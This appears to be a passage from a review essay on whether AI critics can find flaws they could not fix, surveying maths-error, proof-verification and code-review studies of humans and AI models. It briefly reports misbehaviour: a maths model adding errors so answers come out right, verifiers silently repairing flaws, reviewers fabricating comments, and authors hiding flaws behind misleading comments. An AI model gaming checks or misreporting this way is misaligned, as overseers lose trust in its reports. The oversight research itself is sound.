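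Their correction results support the sceptics less than they first appear to. About 48% of the answers under review were already right. After the models had judged and corrected them, with a few worked examples as a guide, an average of 46% were right, so the corrections did slight net harm. When the models corrected only the wrong answers, the average rose to 55%, though part of that gain came from leaving the right answers alone. The figures imply that the average model fixed only 13% of the wrong answers, even with those answers reliably identified for it. GPT-4 fixed about half, but its judging score, which combines precision and recall, was high enough that it must have flagged at least three-quarters. For the strongest model in the study, detecting a wrong answer was therefore easier than repairing it. Nobody measured whether it could locate the mistakes within those answers.

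### Locating the first wrong step

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, did measure that. They gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions to maths problems and asked for the first wrong step. Some prompts also included a reference solution. In others, the model first used the reference to correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, then compared the corrected version with the original to find the error. The table shows how often three of the models correctly identified the first wrong step.

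| | Problem and student's solution only | With reference solution | With corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grade-school problems** (guessing: 18%) | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 65% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| **Harder problems** (guessing: 10%) | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 43% | 50% | 51% |

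Llama 3.1 405B can solve about 97% of the easier problems, but even when it had a correct solution, it missed the first error in an attempt more than a third of the time. Across models, solving a problem was only weakly related to locating the error in someone else's attempt at it.

When the researchers checked a sample of 90 corrected solutions, most models' corrections were accurate more than 93% of the time. With the reference available, the models repaired solutions more reliably than they located errors, and for most of them the repair made locating easier. Much of this success depended on the reference, though, and a programmer fixing a new bug can't count on having one. One model trained specifically for maths, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, often left the original mistake in place and added further ones so that the final answer came out right, much as a software patch can pass its tests without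 fixing the bug.

A test that demands the exact first step may also understate what a critic has found. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) describes a solution that reversed the signs of sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 identified that error but scored nothing because it gave the step number as 3 instead of 2. Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-4 and GPT-5 assessed solutions much better on problems they could solve themselves. That finding tells us little about locating mistakes, because both models scored 10% or less on solutions that contained an error, and nearly all their successes were approvals of correct solutions.

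There is also a deeper reason why the first wrong step is hard to find. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a bad step can look reasonable when it appears and cause a visible contradiction only later. They describe each step *i* with two values:

- *Iᵢ* = 1 if the step follows from the problem and the steps before it;
- *Oᵢ* = 1 if the step gives a valid basis for the next one.

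An ordinary step-by-step checker looks only at *I*. Two solutions can have the same values of *I* but differ in *O*, so no rule based on *I* alone can always find the earliest point where the trouble becomes detectable. Even that point may come after the original mistake, in which case the checker has to reason backwards. Wentworth describes the same problem in a company where 100 people each build one part of a product. When the product fails at launch, everyone can see the failure, but finding out whose part was to blame would be a large project in itself.

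A visible contradiction may be enough for an overseer to reject the work. Repairing the work is harder, because a change made where the error appears may not remove its cause.

In the specification study, models were about equally poor at judging whether a specification had an error and at naming the type of error. Gathani and colleagues nevertheless write that models can tell *that* a specification is probably wrong but struggle to say *what* is wrong. The models agreed with human labels on whether there was an error 64% of the time, but always answering "no error" would have scored 56%, because people had found errors in 44% of the specifications. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.22 for judging whether there was an error and 0.23 to 0.25 for naming its type.

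The models were better at repairing errors than at finding them. Once a person had identified the type of error, the researchers gave the model a short instruction and two or three examples of similar errors with their fixes. This cut the number of flawed specifications from 578 to 238 out of 1,215. The drop is fairly good evidence that finding errors was the bottleneck, although the examples made the repairs easier than usual. The models also introduced new errors by changing parts of the specification they should have left alone.

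### Stronger models and mathematical proofs

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on university-level proofs. The best prover, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral ones. The models also judged 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% for reasons that matched what the experts had found wrong. So for nearly one invalid proof in five, it detected a problem without correctly explaining it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover on the undergraduate problems, but it rejected only 35% of the invalid proofs for the right reasons.

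Those figures show that skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee skill at finding flaws in them, even in strong reasoning models. They don't show that judging proofs is harder than writing them, because the two tests used different material. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed, so the flaws were unusually hard to see.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion using competition problems. The average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed proofs was 77% for the weakest small model and 88% for the best frontier model, a much smaller gap than their difference in size might suggest. When small models missed errors, they often repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases, they supplied a missing argument themselves and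 accepted the proof, in effect repairing a flaw without reporting it.

The researchers had an AI agent search for prompts that would avoid these failures. With the resulting twelve prompts, GPT-OSS-120B, a small open model, found 137 of 140 errors, counting an error as found if the model caught it with any of the prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. One of the most useful prompts had the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

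This supports the witness camp's hope that a modest critic can find many flaws if it searches in enough different ways. The 137 is an optimistic figure, though, because the agent had refined the prompts on those same 140 errors. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so a supervisor who followed up every complaint from all twelve would face false alarms on at least that share of correct proofs. Accepting a proof if at least eight of twelve checks approved it was more balanced, and it brought small models close to frontier ones on other sets of proofs as well.

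### When each view should hold

Finding a flaw can't be harder than finding it and then fixing it. The useful comparison is therefore between the search for a flaw and the repair once somebody has located it. Some repairs avoid the search altogether, like the step limit that makes any program stop, or rewriting a suspect function from scratch. Otherwise, the answer should depend on how well hidden the flaw is and how much of the work the repair has to change:

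| | Small repair | Far-reaching repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap witness** | Both are easy: a misspelt name crashes the program every time | **Finding is easier:** a website stores passwords as plain text, which anyone who opens the database can see, but the fix affects registration, login and every existing account |
| **Hidden flaw** | **Finding is harder:** a calculation goes wrong for one rare input, and the fix is one character | Both are hard: a widely used cipher has a subtle mathematical weakness |

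A flaw moves towards the top row if there is a clear statement of what the work should do, or if the work can be run. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which people can quickly check is working. That is true of faults that users can see, but a fault that occasionally showed private photographs to strangers could belong in the bottom row. An author who is trying to hide a flaw will also try to make it one that belongs in the bottom row.

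How well a critic finds flaws also depends on what it knows. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models were better at checking facts than at producing them only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

The claim that a critic can oversee work it could not do itself depends mostly on the top-right cell, where a critic can prove that something is wrong without knowing how to fix it. In the bottom-left cell, a critic that finds the flaw can probably also fix it. That is useful to the program's owner, but it gives no reason to think a weak critic can supervise a stronger author.

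## What human code reviewers catch, miss and get wrong

Programmers have reviewed each other's code for most of the history of software, so their record is the baseline for any AI critic. When researchers plant bugs in code, reviewers typically find about half of them or fewer. In everyday review, most comments are not about bugs. This may have causes other than reviewers being bad at finding bugs, though people often cite both findings as evidence that they are.

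### From inspections to pull requests

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM described formal inspections, in which a moderator led a small team through a program before anyone tested it. Team members prepared, met to go through the code, and later checked that the author had corrected the errors they recorded. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, and up to 80% in some cases. That figure probably overstates recall, because the total includes only errors that somebody eventually found. Fagan's inspectors also saw the code before tests had removed the easy bugs. Votta later found that inspectors noticed most defects while preparing alone, which helped persuade teams to drop the meetings.

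*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About 75% were maintainability problems, such as confusing names or structure, which make code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the software visibly does.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what people at Microsoft expected from code review with what it achieved. Managers and programmers gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But of the 570 review comments they classified, only about 14% concerned defects, while about twice as many suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviews also spread knowledge around the team, though the comments only partly record this.

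*Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) draws on interviews with 12 Google employees, a survey of 44 and the logs of nine million reviewed changes. Google had introduced review mainly to make programmers write code others could understand. Its reviews were small, with a median of 24 changed lines.

### Bugs that researchers planted

None of these studies of everyday review can show what reviewers missed, because nobody knew how many bugs the code contained. Experimenters get around this by planting the bugs themselves.

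In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers, to review five short Java files, without telling them that the files contained two bugs. According to the documentation in one file, customers at levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got none. In another file, a missing `break` statement let the program continue into the next case and charge British customers twice the right amount for shipping. Of the 106 reviewers, 52 found the discount bug, 50 found the missing `break`, and 30 found neither.

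Half the reviewers missed the discount bug, even though a single input, the number 2, is enough to show it and the rule the code broke was written directly above the code.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018), 28 professionals and graduate students reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game, with three planted bugs. They knew the program a little because they had already added three features to it themselves. Across all the reviews, they caught a planted bug 37 times out of a possible 84, or 44%.

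### Telling reviewers what to look for

Some of these misses happen because the reviewer lacks skill, and others because the reviewer is thinking about something else. Two experiments on security flaws help separate these causes.

The earlier study, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), had 146 participants each review about 140 lines of code containing one of two flaws. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which an attacker types in text that the database then runs as part of a command, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found it. In the other, the program accepted a negative amount, which gave the user an unfair benefit, and only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found it. Both flaws have the same basic remedy, checking the input before using it, so the difference in detection rates has little to do with how hard they are to repair. Reviewers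 seem to have recognised SQL injection as a familiar pattern, but to have had to work out the negative-amount attack for themselves.

Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative amount, but 60 of the 146 never found the flaw, even though they had been told it existed. Eight people who missed the negative amount had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

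The later experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), gave reviewers their instructions at the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. One planted flaw wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and the other scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions. The other three were told that the review was about security, and two of these also received a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, some irrelevant to this code, and the other had seven, all relevant.

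| Instructions | Reviewers | Found passwords in log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus 22-question checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus 7-question checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues describe participants with instructions as "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. Recall over both flaws rose from 12% without instructions to 54% with them, which is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction. One participant who had missed the password leak said they had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security".

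An AI critic is usually told to look for bugs. If the human reviewers it is compared with were only asked to "review this code", part of the critic's lead may come from the difference in instructions.

There is only weak evidence that looking for one kind of flaw makes reviewers overlook others. In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described by Fregnan and colleagues, some reviewers first saw a comment pointing out one bug. The comment reminded them of a kind of bug they did not usually look for, and did not make them miss other kinds.

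The checklists added little to the plain instruction, even when every question on them was relevant. Other studies have found mixed results. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) gave 70 developers an ordinary checklist, a checklist that a tool guided them through step by step, or no help. Developers using the guided checklist did better on a small change, and those using the ordinary one did better on one of two large changes. Recall was low in every group, and most participants rarely reviewed code, so the experiment is weak evidence about experienced reviewers. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may get in the way on simple ones.

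### Large changes and late files

Reviewers also miss a larger share of bugs when they have more code to read. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professional developers, review three changes to a text editor. The reviewers found 59% of the bugs in the small change, where they saw 31 lines, and 35% in the two large ones, where they saw 233 and 490 lines.

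The changes contained different bugs, so Baum and colleagues also tracked one type that appeared in both a small and a large change, a call that passes two values in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change. In the large one, they caught an equivalent bug 36% of the time if they reviewed that change second and 40% if they reviewed it last, so tiredness doesn't seem to explain much of the drop. Time may explain more, since reviewers spent about 16 seconds per line on the small change but only about three and seven on the large ones, and those who took longer tended to find more bugs.

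Reviewers can spot some bugs only by combining information from several parts of the code. In one of the two large changes, they found 21% of these bugs and 41% of the rest, but in the other they found 35% of both kinds. Reviewers with better working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, were somewhat better at finding the bugs that required combining information, but almost no better at finding the rest.

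Complex code can lead reviewers to accept incorrect revisions as well as miss individual bugs. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a 2026 survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written made no clear difference.

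The order of the files sometimes matters too. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues had put one buggy file first and the other last, and swapped them for half the group. Reviewers found the discount bug 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. For the missing `break` the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly three-quarters of the participants thought the position of the discount bug had made no difference to them. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), reviewers who read the tests before the main code found more bugs in the tests and just as many in the main code.

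In real projects the effect of order looks much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a reviewed file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file was a bug fix. Among files that were changed again, the rate of missed bugs by this measure was 56.7% for those listed first and 61.5% for those listed thirtieth.

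### False alarms and useless comments

Few studies count how often human reviewers report bugs that aren't there, but Di Biase and colleagues did. Their 28 reviewers found 37 planted bugs, raised seven false alarms and suggested 26 improvements. Excluding the suggestions, the precision of their bug reports was 84%.

Both false alarms the paper quotes came from missing context. One reviewer objected that a loop never used its variable, although a comment in the code explained that the variable was there to count the repetitions. Another thought that only one class used a method, when several did. Six of the seven false alarms came from the 14 people who reviewed two unrelated changes combined in one pull request, and one came from the 14 who saw the same changes separately. With so few people, the size of that difference is very uncertain. But the low total fits the CriticGPT study by McAleese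 and colleagues, in which people invented far fewer bugs than the models did.

Useless comments are more common than false ones. For *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015) interviewed Microsoft developers about which comments had helped them, then trained a classifier and applied it to about 1.5 million comments from five projects. They found that about a third of the comments were not useful. These included false alarms, praise, and questions that reviewers asked to understand the code. The useful share was lower for changes that touched many files and higher for reviewers who already knew the code.

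However, usefulness differs from precision. A suggestion to rename a variable is useful if the author acts on it, even though it reports no bug, and a correct bug report can be useless if the author ignores it.

The best-known complaint about code review is *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft. They argued that reviews often fail to find functional problems serious enough to block a change, although waiting for reviewers is often the slowest part of getting code merged. They reported that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, which is close to Bacchelli and Bird's figure. This shows that reviewers seldom write about bugs, a narrower claim than the title's, because it doesn't measure how many bugs there were to find.

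### Why comment counts cannot give recall

A count of review comments gives at best the number of flaws found, not the total number present, so it can't measure recall on its own. Two comments about bugs could mean that the reviewer found both bugs in a change, or two out of twenty.

Even in the top half of the list, comments are an unreliable sign of flaws. A file may attract comments because it is complicated or controversial, as Rahman, Codabux and Roy point out, or because it is near the top. A file without comments may be correct, or the reviewer may have skipped it. Only 12% of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected had any comment from a human reviewer, but the lack of comments on the rest doesn't show that they were free of bugs or that nobody had read them. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which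 about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. The code may have been secure, or the reviewers may have missed flaws, as other reviewers missed the passwords in the log.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy looked for bugs that surfaced later, which is one way to supply the missing denominator. They found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix in the next pull request. This isn't good evidence that comments fail to prevent bugs, because difficult files probably get more comments and have more bugs. Their measure is also crude, because it identifies a fix by words such as "fix" or "error" in the description of a change. The bug may also be older than the reviewed change or in a part of the file that the reviewer never saw. The share of files with a later fix, 57% to 62%, is therefore not the share of bugs that reviewers missed.

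### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

Planting bugs lets researchers calculate what share of them reviewers find, but planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Baum and colleagues put three bugs into a change of 31 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". A reviewer who finds one bug in such code has good reason to keep looking. The study's figures may also overstate how well reviewers do, because only 50 of the 92 people who submitted the first review finished all three, and those who dropped out had done worse on the first.

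Other features of the experiments make finding bugs harder. Participants usually don't know the program, can't ask its author anything, and lose nothing if they miss a bug. Nobody has measured whether these features outweigh the ones that make finding bugs easier. The recall figures are more trustworthy as comparisons, such as 3% against 46% for the same flaw with different instructions, than as estimates of the share of bugs a team catches at work.

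The choice of bugs matters even more for the question of finding and fixing. Experimenters need bugs that fit into a short piece of code and that everyone will agree are bugs. Such bugs usually have short repairs. One extra character fixes the discount bug, and a single statement fixes the shipping charge. These experiments therefore give many examples of flaws that are easy to fix and surprisingly easy to miss, as Wentworth's side would expect. But they include hardly any obvious flaws whose repair would affect half the program, so they can't show which kind is more common.

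### Why so few comments are about bugs

The low share of comments about bugs has at least three possible explanations, and the evidence supports each of them to some extent.

Bugs may be hard to find. In the experiments, reviewers missed about half of the planted bugs or more, and many missed the security flaws even after hearing that there was something to look for. Real changes also contain bugs that the programmers who wrote them missed. The two large changes that Baum and colleagues chose from the text editor's history for their experiment contained a total of three genuine bugs before any were planted. Two changes are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that reviewers may have had bugs to miss.

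Another possibility is that few bugs are left by the time a reviewer sees the code. Fagan's teams inspected programs before testing, whereas many projects now run automated tests on a pull request before anyone reads it. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such checks, and report that this lets reviewers concentrate on things like design. Reviewers do write about bugs when there are plenty to find. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, with three bugs in about 100 lines, more than half of all comments correctly identified one. Planted bugs can't test this explanation further, because the experimenter has ensured that there are bugs to find.

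Finally, reviewers may have aims other than finding defects. Google introduced review to make code readable, so a reviewer there who asks for a clearer name is doing what the company wanted. The 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues is good evidence that aims matter, since similar reviewers found far more flaws when asked to look for them. At Microsoft, however, most comments were not about defects, even though people said they reviewed code mainly to find them.

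That 2022 experiment gives a rough idea of how much attention and difficulty each contribute. The share of reviewers who missed the password leak fell from 97% without instructions to 54% with them, and for MD5 it fell from 79% to 39%. So for these two flaws, about half of the misses disappeared once reviewers knew what to look for. How many bugs reviewers miss in everyday work is still unknown, because finding out would require an independent and thorough search of ordinary pull requests when they come up for review.

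## What AI code reviewers catch, miss and get wrong

In tests from 2026, AI reviewers found anywhere from less than 1% to about 80% of known flaws. The tests differed in their models, their tasks and the source of their lists of known flaws. Some researchers listed flaws that human reviewers had pointed out, while others listed bugs that reviewers had missed and somebody fixed later. Neither kind of list is complete, and the choice between them greatly affects how good an AI reviewer looks.

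### Flaws that people had already caught

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains the comments that human reviewers wrote on 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects. Eight models reviewed 100 of these pull requests, and GPT-5.2 judged whether their comments raised the same issues as the human ones. When the models saw little more than the diff (the lines that a pull request adds and removes), they found between 21% and 31% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised. DeepSeek V3 did best, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge also classed between 19% (GPT-4o) and 42% (Llama 3.3 70B) of each model's comments as fabricated, meaning that they were factually wrong or referred to code the model had not seen.

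The list consists of the original reviewers' comments, so by definition they found everything on it. Finding a bug they had missed did not increase a model's recall. Kumar concludes that AI review is far below the level of human experts, but no second group of people reviewed the same pull requests for comparison. The estimated gap of 20 to 40 percentage points assumes that another person would find 50% to 70% of the issues. Kumar cites Bacchelli and Bird for that range, although their study classified review comments and did not measure recall.

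Human reviewers also comment on many things besides bugs, such as naming and design. Kumar told the models to report four to six issues that were bugs, needed fixing before the merge or posed a credible risk, so a model that followed these instructions would leave out many of those comments.

All eight models did worse when the prompt also included surrounding code and details of the tests. Kumar thinks the extra material drew their attention away from the changed lines. But the longest prompt held only about 2,500 tokens (word fragments), and the models could not open files as current agents do.

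Newer scores are much higher. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) introduced CRBugBench in October, with 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two company projects. Its reference set contains only bugs that people have verified. Claude Opus 5, at a very high reasoning setting, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, counting only its top five comments on each pull request. Comparing this score with the earlier 31% doesn't measure progress, because CRBugBench leaves out everything that isn't a bug. But the leading models did improve steadily on CRBugBench over six months of 2026.

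### Bugs that people had let through

For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that the original reviewers had let through, starting from SWE-Bench, a well-known collection of real bug reports and fixes from Python projects. For each fix, they found the earlier pull request that had last changed the faulty lines, then asked AI systems to review it as if it were new. Each of the 174 pull requests in the main test contains one known defect.

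With a single attempt, GPT-5-mini found 23.4% of the defects and GPT-5.2 found 28.9%. After criticising and revising their own reviews, they found 33.7% and 33.0%. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, did worse, as did Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

The people who approved this code caught none of the 174 defects, so catching a third of them is more useful than it sounds next to 80%. If GPT-5.2 had reviewed the pull requests alongside them, it would have pointed out about 57 of the defects before they reached users. The defects were probably harder to spot than average, since they had already survived one review. But somebody would have had to read about 1,600 comments, or 28 for every known defect found.

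Most of the comments that didn't identify the known defect may still have been valid. Pereira and colleagues also measured usefulness, the share of comments that either identify the known defect or make some other valid point. Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% for usefulness but found only 8.1% of the defects. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments seemed sensible could easily overestimate how many bugs it finds.

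Ratings of usefulness are also much less consistent than measures of detection. Three AI judges read the same comments by Gemini Code Assist and rated 58%, 78% and 98% of them useful, while their figures for detection were all between 7.5% and 8.6%. Under their lenient instructions, a comment counted as noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. People don't agree much better. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into hits, valid suggestions and noise, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 48% to 75%.

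One of the defects was in Django, a framework for building websites. To delete a database index, Django looked for anything on the same columns that was marked as an index. A rule that values must be unique is also marked as an index, so if the columns had such a rule, Django found two matches and crashed. The fix adds one condition to the search. One of GPT-5.2's comments on the pull request warned instead that the code would not run on versions of Python older than 2.7, and the developers who checked the comment called it noise.

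That comment mentions a syntax style used throughout the pull request, which suggests that a general tidy-up touched the faulty line without creating the fault. When the last change to a line is not the one that broke it, a reviewer loses marks for missing a bug that was already there.

CRBugBench also includes bugs that people found only after the merge. Claude Opus 5, the best AI reviewer, caught 64.2% of these, compared with 79.6% of the bugs people caught in time, so the bugs people miss do seem harder for AI too. But if AI reviewers missed the same bugs as people, they would have found very few of these. The systems that Pereira and colleagues built could not run code or use tools, and their models were several versions behind by late 2026. Even CRBugBench's scores predate the strongest models now available, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

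### Searching a whole program

Reviewers of a pull request know where to look. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents search entire projects without that guidance. They copied 20 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They then went through the next 18 months of changes and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in those copies and that the maintainers had since fixed. AI models did most of the sorting, and the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 bugs they checked by hand.

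Agents told to audit a project in one session reported only a handful of bugs and found less than 1% of the list. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 groups of files and gave each group to a separate session, which could still open the rest of the project. This raised recall roughly tenfold. They tested ten models, some at several levels of reasoning effort. These are six of the results:

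| Model and reasoning effort | Bugs reported | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, very high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

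The highest recall any model reached was 20.8%, and the highest precision was 8.1%. Recall depended mostly on how many bugs a model reported. A reviewer that reports more bugs usually gets a smaller share right, as McAleese and colleagues found with CriticGPT, but GPT-5.6 Luna reported over three times as many bugs at its highest effort setting as at its lowest with no loss of precision.

Measured precision was only 7%, but most of the other 93% of reports were probably real bugs outside the list. Judging by the pace of fixes so far, Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers will have fixed 5,200 to 5,900 bugs from the January copy within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. Since the list has only 2,457, a perfect reviewer that reported exactly the bugs that will be fixed would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

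To check whether the reported bugs were real, the researchers gave 100 reports from each of nine models to a panel of AI judges. They told the judges to demonstrate each bug with input that a real user might enter. The judges confirmed about 85% of the reports overall, and 84% of those that matched nothing on the list. The rate was 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and at least 89% for the other six models.

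A person graded 180 of the reports and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide. But either the person or the panel could not decide on 49 of the 180, and the 85% excludes undecided reports, so the true share of real bugs may be somewhat lower.

A real bug may still not be worth fixing. At ten minutes per report, checking all 8,285 reports from GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 1,400 hours. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed after ten years. They argue that this reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers were only short of time, the bugs they leave would be the same kinds as the bugs they fix.

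That argument is only partly convincing. Maintainers often learn about a bug because a user ran into it, so the list may reflect what people notice as much as what matters to them. An agent's unmatched report could describe a harmless oddity or a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, and the benchmark counts both the same way.

### Which flaws AI reviewers find

Paina and colleagues sorted the bugs into 33 types and compared the agents' reports with the maintainers' fixes. These are some of the largest differences:

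| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| No handling of an extreme value, such as an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| No code for one form of input that the program should accept | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |
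| Advertised feature that nobody wrote | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Agents tend to find faults that a reader can see in a few lines, such as a comparison that uses "greater than" where it needs "at least". To notice a missing case, a reader has to know that the program should accept that input. Maintainers fix more of these missing cases, probably because users try the input and complain. This fits the sceptics' point that omissions are hard to spot without a clear idea of what the work should do.

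A wrong comparison usually takes a small edit to correct, so agents could probably also repair many of the bugs they are best at finding. Paina and colleagues did not test this. The agents' bug reports had a format that includes a suggested fix, but the scoring compared only the description, the location and the code.

The agents mostly read the code and seldom ran the programs as a user would. About 11% of the bugs maintainers found appeared only in a particular environment, such as one operating system, compared with 5% of the bugs agents found. Another 4% of the maintainers' finds were visible only in the output, such as a badly drawn chart, compared with under 1% of the agents'. Agents might find more of both kinds if they ran the software and looked at the results.

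Agents also agree with each other far more than with maintainers. Within a typical bug type, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped about six times as much as a run overlapped with the maintainers' fixes. The agreement extends across companies. Another model found one of the maintainers' bugs 87% of the time if Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of the time if Luna had never found it. Picking bugs at random within each type would have given 12% to 17% in either case.

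A second AI reviewer finds fewer additional bugs than its own recall would suggest, which matters for plans that use one model to supervise another. Running the same model several times helps a little. Five runs of Muse Spark together found 26.7% of the maintainers' bugs, while one run found about 16%.

Stronger models catch severe defects more often than moderate ones. In the tests by Pereira and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 46% of the high-severity defects and 27% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, since a supervisor cares most about serious flaws, but both stronger models still missed more than half of them. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven defects that came from missing or misunderstood requirements. Seven is too few to prove anything, though one would expect this result if unstated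 requirements are the hard part of code review.

Two other weaknesses resemble those of human reviewers. Agents on CRBugBench did worse on large pull requests and on ones that mixed different kinds of change, much as people find fewer bugs when they have more code to read. They also sometimes relied on misleading descriptions of the change or misleading comments in the code. In ordinary work such text is an honest mistake, but an author could also write it deliberately to hide a flaw.

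### Reviews that take several rounds

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested models on the whole cycle of review and revision. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 review tasks in five programming languages. The reviews last 3.8 rounds on average. In each round, a model is given the latest changes and the discussion so far, and must list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or reappeared.

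Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall of the seven models, 63%, with 58% precision. GPT-5.2 had 56% recall and 62% precision, and Qwen3 Max, the weakest, had 34% recall and 46% precision. These figures cannot be compared with those from single reviews. Human reviewers had raised the defects in the reference set, and by the later rounds a model could read about many of them in the discussion. Zheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which three runs of their AI labelling agreed completely, which probably removed the more confusing cases.

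Even with this help, the models gave the wrong status to some defects they had correctly identified. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the status right 80% of the time, but Qwen3 Max only 44%. The most common mistake was calling a resolved defect new. About a third of false alarms came from confusing old versions of the code with the current one, 28% from treating an optional suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect, and 22% from not knowing the project's conventions.

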